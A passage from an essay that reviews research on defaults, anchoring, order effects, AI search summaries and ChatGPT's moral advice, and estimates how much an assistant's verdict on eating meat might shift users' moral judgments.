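Simmons and colleagues also think an average effect of zero is implausible, and that it's more likely the corrections for publication bias don't work. Some nudges, including defaults, have large effects, so the average could be zero only if others backfired badly. Simmons and colleagues add that publication bias can also make effects look smaller than they are, because researchers may not bother to test a default whose effect everyone expects.

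Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They conceded that "No Overall Evidence" would have been a better title, and noted that their letter had allowed that some nudges work. But they defended using averages to temper surprising results. In one study in the collection, text messages about bedtime appeared to have a huge effect (d = 1.18) on the sleep of 20 white teenagers, but no effect on the whole sample of 46. Combining that large effect with the results of similar studies lowers the estimate to 0.07, which is surely the better estimate for anyone planning to send such messages. They estimate that 21.5% of the nudges in the data have a true effect above 0.3.

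The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack re-examined the data in September 2026, in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The near-zero averages come from models that assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Most of the published effects are small and positive, with a long tail of large ones, which looks like the right half of a bell curve centred near zero. The models therefore add a left half, made up of nudges that backfired and were never published. Schimmack points out that the same data would arise if few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot, and that the data alone can't show which account is right.

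Schimmack then calculates the average true effect among nudges that work in the intended direction. It is 0.26 in Maier and colleagues' model, 0.44 in a model like one of Szaszi and colleagues', and 0.37 in his own, which makes no assumption about negative effects. These averages are this high partly because they exclude nudges that backfire. If effects spread symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive half would average about 0.24, even though the average across all nudges would be zero. The figures therefore describe how strong nudges are when they succeed, and someone with an untried nudge also needs to know how often nudges fail. Schimmack's point about the bell curve still holds, and the default studies fit his lopsided distribution well, with 46 clearly positive results and only two clearly negative ones, unless many failures went unpublished.

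Later work also shows that the corrected average depends on the method of correction. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, consider researchers who adjust their analysis little by little, for instance by dropping outliers, until the result just reaches statistical significance. Such results are smaller than those that reach it without adjustment, so they can bring the published average closer to the true effect. In the nudge data this may have offset as much as 54% of the bias, and the corrected average is about 0.17. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, applied Maier and colleagues' method to 144 estimates and found strong support for an average of zero. When they left out the models that rely on precision, the evidence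 was inconclusive. The average of their 11 estimates for nudges fell from 0.35 to 0.17 after correction, and the evidence on nudges was inconclusive with or without those models.

Wider reviews report small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other methods, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a review of 14 meta-analyses of nudges, in which the corrected average was indistinguishable from zero and most of the meta-analyses were of low quality. That review deserves less weight than the others because Stehlík doesn't name who wrote it.

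#### What survives for defaults

Defaults hold up better than nudges in general when researchers correct for unpublished studies. One correction, called trim-and-fill, plots results against their precision and fills any gap on one side with mirror images of the results on the other. When Szaszi and colleagues applied it to all nudges, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, it added eight missing studies with large effects, and the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues, like Simmons and colleagues, suspect that researchers rarely publish yet another strong default effect. Trim-and-fill is crude when results vary this much, so the rise is no reason to believe the true average is 0.80, but it suggests that the studies missing from the literature on defaults are not mainly ones with weak results.

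Smaller meta-analyses also find that defaults have an effect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, but this is based on only 14 results and has an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* describes a meta-analysis of 78 nudges meant to reduce meat-eating, in which the 12 defaults were the only kind that worked. So defaults often change choices, but the average size of their effect is less certain. The 0.68 estimate may well be too high, since nobody has applied the harsher corrections to that set of studies.

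### Organs, vaccines and the end of life

Choosing a phone contract is very different from judging whether something is wrong. Some default studies are more relevant to moral judgment because they concern choices that involve people's values.

Organ donation is the best-known example. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that the share of people signed up is in the high nineties in countries where people must opt out, and in the tens where they must opt in. But opt-out countries count everyone who hasn't objected, including people who have never thought about donation, so their figures measure legal status rather than opinion.

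A registration leads to a transplant only if the donor dies in circumstances that leave the organs usable and the hospital can act in time. White and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Parsons as evidence that donation did not increase after a switch to an opt-out default. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), which draws on 123 randomised trials by academics along with other data, reports more generally that nudges have less effect when people have little motivation to begin with, and when researchers measure a broad outcome instead of the narrow one that the nudge targets. White and colleagues also list one experiment on organ donation in which the default made no difference even to sign-up.

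An opt-out default clearly failed to increase consent to vaccination in a study by Reiter and colleagues. Parents decided whether their sons should have the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. When parents had to opt in, 75% agreed, compared with only 52% when they had to opt out. Scepticism about whoever set the default could explain this, as with the shoppers, but we can't tell from the figures alone.

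End-of-life care is perhaps the closest this literature comes to a moral question. In an advance directive, people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves, such as whether doctors should try to prolong their life or focus on their comfort. Researchers can test the effect of defaults by giving people forms that differ only in which answer is already selected. The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues included several such studies, along with one about resuscitating newborn babies. In one of the advance directive studies, Halpern and colleagues (2013) reported that the default influenced the goals patients set for their own care. Across the whole meta-analysis, defaults on health choices were not clearly stronger or weaker than other defaults.

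A pre-selected answer may sway people even on an important decision if they have no settled preference about it. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that people can care a great deal about a decision and still lack such a preference, either because they have never faced it or because their values point both ways. They expect importance to make people work harder at the decision, which would weaken a default that relies on saving effort but not necessarily one that people take as advice. People can also lack a settled preference on a contested moral question. For example, someone may care a great deal about doing right by animals and have no idea whether eating meat is wrong.

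A directive is still a choice, however, and we can't tell from the 2013 study whether a default would change what patients believe about a good death.

### Time to decide

In a typical default experiment, people face a small decision they can make in seconds. White and colleagues tested whether this partly explains why defaults work. In four experiments, participants earned an extra 10 cents and decided whether to give it to charity. The default was to donate for some participants and to keep the money for others.

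In the first experiment, people could take as long as they liked, and the default had no effect overall, with 50% donating in one group and 48% in the other. Those who decided in under 1.6 seconds tended to go along with the default, and those who took longer than 3.9 seconds tended to go against it. But quick deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways, so the later experiments gave some people two seconds to choose and others unlimited time.

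The fourth and largest experiment had 637 participants from a representative American sample. With unlimited time, 66% donated when donating was the default and 64% when it wasn't. With two seconds to decide, 86% donated when it was the default, and far fewer when it wasn't. The default had an even stronger effect on people who didn't know about the time limit, which White and colleagues take as a sign that people who notice the pressure try to correct for it.

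White and colleagues pooled these experiments with their pilot studies, for a total of 2,359 people. They estimate that people with two seconds to decide donated 78% of the time when donating was the default and 33% when it was not. With unlimited time, the figures were 61% and 51%. On the arcsine scale, the default's effect was about 0.94 with two seconds and 0.20 with unlimited time.

Some of this may simply reflect people running out of time, which leaves them with whatever was already selected and need not involve any change of mind. Even people with "unlimited" time decided quickly in two of the experiments, taking about six seconds on average. Earlier studies that compared decisions of 20 seconds with decisions of a minute, or of four and a half minutes with five, found that extra time did not change the default's effect. Automatic enrolment also raises participation in pension plans,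 even though employees have weeks to decide. Time pressure therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, but the results suggest that a good part of the effect in hurried settings will not appear in unhurried ones.

### Which of the explanations carry over to a moral answer

An assistant's verdict that eating meat is wrong can work like a default only if at least one of the three explanations applies to it.

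Endorsement is the explanation that best fits an AI assistant. An employee has to infer from a pre-ticked box that the company recommends the plan, whereas the assistant states its recommendation outright. Its influence will depend on how much users trust it. A user who thinks the assistant is well read and impartial has a reason to go along with it, while one who thinks its maker has an agenda may react like the sceptical shoppers and lean the other way. But stating the recommendation openly also weakens the comparison with defaults, because it is then simply advice, which people may follow for the same reasons they would follow a friend's. An even-handed answer recommends no view, so endorsement doesn't pull users towards either side, though they may still take the answer as a sign that they should stay undecided.

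Ease favours accepting the assistant's answer for some people but not for others. A lifelong vegetarian or a cattle farmer will find it easiest to read the verdict and carry on as before. Someone who has no view and wants one, perhaps because their daughter has just announced that she has stopped eating meat, will find it easier to adopt an answer that comes with a reason than to spend time working out an opinion. Asking for the other side is easy, but the user has to realise that it is worth hearing and then weigh it. Opting out takes effort because of this thinking, and default experiments require very little of it.

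People using an AI assistant mostly don't face the kind of time pressure that White and colleagues created. A chat window has no countdown, and reading even a short answer takes longer than two seconds. A moral view also can't take effect because time ran out, as a donation can. The study's unlimited-time condition, which had an effect of 0.20, is therefore the better model for AI conversations.

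Endowment hardly applies at first. People resist giving up what they feel is theirs, and a verdict they have just read doesn't feel that way yet. An opinion they already held is more likely to, so endowment protects that opinion against the assistant's verdict. That could change later if the user repeats the verdict to friends or starts to cook differently. An answer can also benefit from the appeal of the status quo from the start. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel in which merely labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive. An assistant that opens with "Most people consider eating meat acceptable" may have a similar influence without giving a verdict.

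On a moral question, one of the three mechanisms works at full strength, another works mainly on people who have no view, and the third tends to favour the person's existing view. Firmly held preferences should weaken the effect further if Jachimowicz and colleagues are right about why defaults have less effect on environmental choices. This suggests an effect well below 0.68.

A rough guess for the part of the effect that is properly a default effect is d = 0.2 between people who read opposite verdicts, similar to the effect among the unhurried donors. If opinion is otherwise evenly split, about 55% would agree in one group and 45% in the other. Compared with reading nothing, reading either verdict would shift agreement by about five percentage points. The effect would vary widely, with almost no movement among vegetarians and cattle farmers and much more among undecided people who trust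 the assistant.

An experiment could find a larger shift than this estimate without refuting it, because the experiment would also measure the effect of the reasons in the answer. Seeing the answer first may also influence later judgments, an effect the default studies did not isolate.

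## What coming first adds: anchors, placement and the loss of "I don't know"

An assistant's answer often arrives before the user has worked out a view, and that timing alone may influence what they think next, even if they think carefully. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that whatever comes first can sway later judgments. Most of it concerns numbers and facts, and the main experiments on moral judgments used philosophers' dilemmas and involved no assistant.

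### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of the first value or view people meet to pull their later judgments toward it. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among people who got 65, even though the number had obviously come from a wheel.

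The procedure also works without a wheel. *What have I just done?* gives the example of the Mississippi River. People who first consider whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles give larger estimates of its length than people who first consider the same question with 70 miles.

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, made such results comparable across questions. They first had a calibration group estimate each quantity without any anchor. They then took a low estimate from that group (the 15th percentile) and a high one (the 85th percentile), and used these as the anchors for other people. The strength of the effect is the anchoring index:

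index = (median after the high anchor − median after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the African countries, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 in Hedges' g, a measure very close to Cohen's d. This is larger than the 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults, and it stayed large after corrections for publication bias, unlike the average for nudges overall. But about 94% of the variation across results reflects real differences in the effect rather than chance. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was random, when people saw it without comparing anything with it, and when it measured something other than what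 they were estimating. Incentives also weakened it. *Anchoring in economics*, which pools 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

#### Dice in the courtroom

Criminal sentencing brings anchoring closer to ethics, because a sentence partly expresses how much punishment someone deserves. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested whether random numbers influence legal professionals. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with 13 years' experience on average read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told the figure was random. Those who saw the higher figure gave longer sentences.

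Some of them may not have believed that the figure was random, so in the next experiment junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) report in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* that the average sentence was 5.28 months after a three and 7.81 months after a nine. The anchoring index, calculated from averages instead of medians, is 2.53/6, or about 0.42. Yet 79% of the lawyers said the number on the dice was irrelevant to their decision.

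The dice result may be unusually strong, since random numbers have had weaker effects in other studies. But other evidence also points to anchoring in court. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Guthrie, Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2015) found anchoring in damage awards and criminal sentences among more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of legal studies that found an average effect of 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one, just as opposite defaults differ more from each other than either does from no default.

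In real trials, the prosecution usually gives the first figure. Englich reports that even defence lawyers shift their recommendations towards it, apparently without noticing, and suggests that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

#### Whether a verdict can be an anchor

An assistant that calls eating meat wrong doesn't normally give a number, so whether anchoring applies depends on what causes the effect. Englich lists four explanations. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, the number may stay in their minds, they may take it as a hint from whoever mentioned it, or comparing it with the true value may bring to mind facts that fit it.

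If a verdict contains no number, its influence can't come from a number lingering in the mind. The explanation that people take the anchor as a hint is much the same as endorsement, one of the proposed reasons why defaults work. The idea that comparison brings certain facts to mind is more promising. Someone who reads that eating meat is wrong, and wonders whether that could be true, may first recall what they know about factory farms. Those facts are then fresh in their mind when they decide. If this is right, the influence could survive careful thought, because the verdict affects what the person thinks about.

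Another problem is that when researchers ask people to rate the wrongness of something like eating meat from 0 to 100, an anchor could change their rating without changing their opinion. Similarly, two judges may agree on how serious a theft is but disagree on how many months in prison that amounts to, and a number they have just heard could determine how they convert seriousness into months.

Anchors may shift people's estimates more easily than their choices. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, found that irrelevant numbers had large effects on judgments of risk, but people who had seen a high number chose the same treatments as people who had seen a low one.

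### Order effects on moral dilemmas

Experiments on order give more direct evidence about moral judgments. Researchers present the same cases to everyone but vary which comes first. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups this way, and found that order influenced all three to a similar degree. The study addressed an objection to earlier experiments. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that those experiments had tested almost only lay people, and some philosophers had replied that the results gave no evidence about trained experts.

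In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether experts could resist the influence of order. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In both cases, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In the Switch case, flipping a switch diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

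| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

A rating of 4, the midpoint of the scale, means neither good nor bad. So on average, people who saw Switch first rated flipping the switch as slightly good, while people who had just judged Push or Drop rated it as slightly bad. Judgments of Push hardly changed. Some moral judgments are therefore much easier to shift than others, even among cases that philosophers often discuss together.

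Ratings can change merely because people use the scale differently, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman also counted how many people gave both cases the same rating. For Switch and Push, 24% did so when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. Differences in how people used the scale can't easily explain this result, because each person rated both cases on the same scale.

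The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but order influenced them just as much. It also influenced philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated both cases the same when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller among other philosophers, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

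The effect on general principles is less certain. Participants also said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw it second. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no clear difference. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is about a general practice, so it may be more like the questions about principles than the ones about boxcars.

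Researchers disagree about why order matters. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2023) identifies two leading explanations, one based on the emotions a case arouses and the other on its causal structure. Some of the effect might be reasonable, because a person who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that using the switch also kills someone and judge it more harshly for that reason.

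In these experiments, the influence came from the participants' own earlier judgment of a different case, not from someone telling them what to think. The results therefore suggest that what comes first can shift moral judgments by a few tenths of a standard deviation, sometimes more, but not that an assistant's verdict would shift them as far.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) separates the order of cases from the order of information within a single case. The second applies to an even-handed answer about eating meat, which has to present one side first. Two answers that give the same arguments in a different order could therefore influence readers differently.

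### The top of the page

Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the links. Xu, Dash and colleagues (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025) tested how much these summaries influence readers and whether their position on the page matters. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had a fixed set of 12 results, shown in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones.

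A control group saw only these results. The other participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and could use only what was already on the page, so they repeated one side's points without giving readers new information. This makes the experiment a better test of presentation than one that compares a persuasive essay with nothing.

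Participants then rated how good, beneficial and wise the practice was and how likely they were to do it, and said whether they supported restricting it or a similar policy. The table shows how far their answers shifted towards the summary's side, measured in Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Benefits summary vs none | Harms summary vs none | Benefits summary, top vs middle | Harms summary, top vs middle |
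|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Summaries shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Putting them at the top instead of the middle added 0.10 for benefits and 0.17 for harms. The increase for harms is statistically significant, as is the combined increase, but the increase for benefits alone is not. Position had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

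The first two columns average over both positions, so we can work out the effect at each position. A benefits summary shifted attitudes by about 0.30 at the top and 0.20 in the middle, and a harms summary by about 0.35 and 0.18. At least half of the influence of a summary at the top therefore came from having a summary at all.

In the same figures, the gap between readers of a benefits summary and readers of a harms summary was about 0.66 when the summaries were at the top and 0.39 when they were in the middle. The top position widened the gap by about 0.27, but the standard errors Xu and colleagues report are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 0.07 to 0.47.

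Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of position to anchoring and to people's tendency to remember what they read first. A simpler explanation may be that more people read the top of a page than the middle. Participants spent about as long on the page with or without a summary, but time on the page doesn't show which parts they read.

Summaries of benefits had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic or who trusted AI in general. Summaries of harms showed neither pattern for attitudes, but they had more influence on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI more. These results partly support the expectation that undecided people who trust an assistant will change their views most.

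Whether raw milk is harmful is largely a question of fact, so even someone with strong moral principles has reason to revise their view after reading a summary of the health evidence. Participants also gave their ratings right after seeing a page where they couldn't click anything. Still, an assistant in a chat can also open with its verdict on eating meat or give it after the arguments on both sides. If the health results carried over, opening with the verdict would add 0.1 to 0.2 to the shift in people's stated views, and perhaps nothing to the change in what they eat.

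### Losing "I don't know"

A first answer can also affect whether people take a view at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could write "I don't know" or leave the box blank, and the researchers counted both as suspending judgment.

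Some participants could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment it answered live, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used answers it had given earlier. In three experiments, some people also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for suspending judgment.

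| Experiment | How the AI's answer appeared | Suspended judgment, no money at stake: without AI / with AI | Suspended judgment, money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | 36% / 6% | not tested |
| 1b | On request | 44% / 3% | not tested |
| 2 | On request | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3 | On request | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

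Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. The fourth experiment is the most relevant to first answers, because the AI's reply appeared unprompted and had much the same effect. People without AI said "I don't know" less often in the second experiment than in the others. The researchers suspect this is because participants had to rate their confidence after each question, which may have encouraged guessing.

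Those confidence ratings suggest that people weren't answering only because the form asked them to. With no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Yet in the experiments that recorded accuracy, again with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of answers right and people with it got 9.2%. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

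In the third experiment, people were more careful when money was at stake. They consulted the AI for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They also suspended judgment more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants had no easy way to know that. Someone who has found assistants reliable has some reason to accept an answer about a film, and more reason to give that answer than to leave a blank. The experiments show that an available answer changes whether people commit to one, but not that the change is irrational, and the researchers note that they haven't tested an AI that is usually right.

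For something similar to happen with a moral question, the assistant would have to offer a view the user can adopt. A verdict on eating meat gives users an answer to copy, as the answer to a film question does. An even-handed survey or a refusal doesn't, and a survey might make people more willing to say they don't know.

Users would also have to be undecided to begin with. In most of these experiments, people without AI left about a third of the questions unanswered, so that share had plenty of room to fall. If only 5% of people are unsure whether eating meat is wrong, a verdict can lower that figure by at most five percentage points. It could fall much further on an unfamiliar question, such as whether parents may choose an embryo for its likely intelligence, because more people would be unsure to begin with.

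Finally, people would have to accept that they can take a moral view from someone else. Hardly anyone minds learning the colour of a uniform that way, but many people may mind moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without seeing for oneself why it is right. Those who do might read the verdict and still answer "I'm not sure".

If all these conditions held, the loss would also be harder to measure than on a film question, where researchers can count the correct answers that people abandoned. A contested moral question has no agreed answer to check against, so researchers could report that fewer people suspended judgment but not that more people were wrong.

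### Judging before and after the advice

The participants in these two AI studies saw the AI's text before they gave an opinion. Other researchers ask for an opinion first, then show the advice, then ask again. They usually report the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice, divided by how far the advice was from the person's first opinion:

weight of advice = (final opinion − first opinion) / (advice − first opinion)

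Suppose someone rates the wrongness of eating meat at 40 out of 100. An assistant rates it at 80, and the person then changes their rating to 52. The weight of advice is (52 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.3. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative value means they moved away from it. The measure is undefined if the advice matches the person's first rating. It also requires advice on the same scale as the rating, so a researcher would have to assign a number to a plain "yes, it's wrong" to use the measure.

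*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. Moving about halfway would generally be more rational if the adviser is well-meaning and independent. So people who have already formed an opinion tend to give advice too little weight, which is the opposite of what happened with the film questions.

The weight of advice is closely related to the anchoring index. Suppose that everyone would have given some estimate without an anchor, and that the anchor pulls each person a fraction w of the way towards it:

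final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

If two similar groups see different anchors, subtracting one group's median from the other's cancels out their own estimates and leaves w × (high anchor − low anchor). The anchoring index therefore equals w, the weight people give an anchor when they haven't stated an opinion beforehand.

By this measure, the number from the wheel of fortune had a weight of 0.36 and the number from the dice 0.42, compared with about 0.30 for typical advice to people who had already judged. Meaningless numbers had at least as much weight as real advice, which suggests that forming an opinion first offers some protection. But the comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed. The wheel and the dice are also famous examples, and random anchors generally have weaker effects.

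In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, people who judged first were still influenced by an AI. The study asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to estimate again two weeks later with an AI's figure on the screen. The AI's figure influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the pathologists' own earlier ones did. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned a correct assessment. The AI had more influence under time pressure and less on pathologists with more experience. The two-week gap may explain part of the AI's influence, since few people would remember their exact estimate of an image for that long, whereas someone who has just typed their view of eating meat still remembers it.

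Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk gave AI advice an average weight of 0.54. In both medical studies the AI was a specialised tool for a question with a correct answer, so doctors had good reason to listen to it. Users have less reason to think an assistant is better placed to judge a contested moral question than they are, so I expect the weight to be lower there.

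A direct test would show two groups the same verdict on eating meat, but ask one group to rate how wrong eating meat is before seeing it. Suppose that people who see no verdict give an average rating of 45, people who read the verdict first give 55, and people who rate first move from 45 to 51. Judging first would then have cut the verdict's influence from ten points to six. That wouldn't prove that the people who rated first had thought harder. In the boxcar experiments, people's first judgments influenced their later ones, and a user who has just committed to a view may stick to it to be consistent. Asking users to judge first could make them more likely to keep their initial opinion, whether or not they had thought it through.

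## How far a chatbot's moral advice moves people

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers began to test the effect of an assistant that tells people what is right. The experiments on defaults, anchors and order did not include such an assistant.

### The footbridge experiments

For *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some replies were for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers then showed each participant one reply together with a trolley problem. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from ChatGPT and others that the same text came from a human "moral advisor".

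Among people who read ChatGPT's advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63% said that pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against it. The published version of the study, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, calls the chatbot's arguments well phrased but not particularly deep, so it was unclear whether the arguments themselves had any influence.

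Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, using two of the 2022 replies, one for the sacrifice and one against. Some participants saw only the recommendation, with the reasons removed. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis said that pushing the stranger was right. The last column uses the arcsine conversion.

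| Adviser | Reasons | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 0.89 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 1.14 |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% | 1.22 |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% | 1.26 |

The human adviser seems to have influenced participants slightly more than ChatGPT did, and advice without reasons slightly more than advice with reasons, but chance could explain both differences. Participants rated the advice as more plausible when it came with reasons, though they didn't follow it more often.

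Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any recommendation, because it relieves them of the decision, and that they justify following it afterwards. Their evidence that people justify it afterwards is indirect. People who followed the advice rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than a human adviser's, but they rated the same text as more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it. The researchers think people raised their opinion of the argument to make up for ChatGPT's lack of authority.

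Another possible explanation for why the reasons made no difference is that a bare recommendation can prompt people to think of reasons themselves. The main ones here are easy to think of, namely that five lives are more than one and that pushing the stranger uses him as a tool. Still, advice that gave no reasons influenced people just as much as advice that did. On Piedrahita and Vermaire's account, that makes the effect look more like a nudge than like persuasion.

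ChatGPT's reasoned advice had an effect size of 0.89, a gap of 43 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 0.68 for defaults. But the average for defaults covers many different choices, while the 0.89 comes from a single dilemma. Krügel and colleagues chose that dilemma because advice had influenced people's judgments of it surprisingly strongly in their first experiment. They note that ChatGPT now recognises the trolley problem and no longer takes a side on it.

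### What the footbridge results leave open

Both experiments analysed only participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In the first, 767 of 1,851 participants (41%) could. If the advice had no effect on the others, the gap across all participants shrinks from 38 points to about 16. That assumption is pessimistic, since people can forget where advice came from and still be influenced by it. But an assistant's users include people who skim its answers, and the experiments excluded people like them.

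The filter may also have made the groups less comparable. Of the people who passed it in the follow-up, 681 had read advice to push and 588 had read advice not to. A difference that large would be unusual if the researchers had assigned equal numbers to each side and the filter had removed people at random.

Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so the results can't show which advice changed people's judgments. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports that of 111 people in Japan who received no advice, 22.5% said that pushing the stranger was right. If Americans would have answered similarly, ChatGPT's advice to push produced nearly all of the gap between the two groups, and its advice not to push had almost no effect. In the organ donation experiment, one of the two defaults likewise produced most of the difference.

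However, when Ikeda gave other participants advice on the footbridge dilemma, it had no clear effect in either direction, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from an expert in morality. Each group had about 110 people, so the study could have missed a 10-point gap but is unlikely to have missed a 43-point gap. Advice did shift judgments of the switch version, where opinion was almost evenly split without advice.

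Ikeda suggests that logical advice has little influence on judgments that come from strong negative feelings, and that Japanese participants may have been especially hard to persuade. Differences in method could also explain the result. Ikeda used new advice written by GPT-4 and analysed all 1,814 people who received advice, not only those who remembered it. The no-advice group was a separate, earlier sample that answered several questions in a row. The large American effect may therefore depend on the country, the wording of the advice or the exclusion of people who didn't remember it.

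Krügel and colleagues also asked people in the first experiment whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. This is consistent with the 38-point gap between the two groups, which can arise if only about one person in five changes their answer, averaged over the groups. But the judgments people said they would have made without advice still differed according to which advice they had read. If people could discount the advice's influence, the two groups would have given similar answers.

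### Chatbots built to argue for one theory

Regular users may read much more than a single reply about a trolley, so Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested repeated exposure to one moral outlook. They used instructions to turn GPT-4o into two chatbots. One argued from deontology, the view that morality consists in following rules such as not killing, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and made their own judgment after each discussion.

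#### Separating two reasons for the same answer

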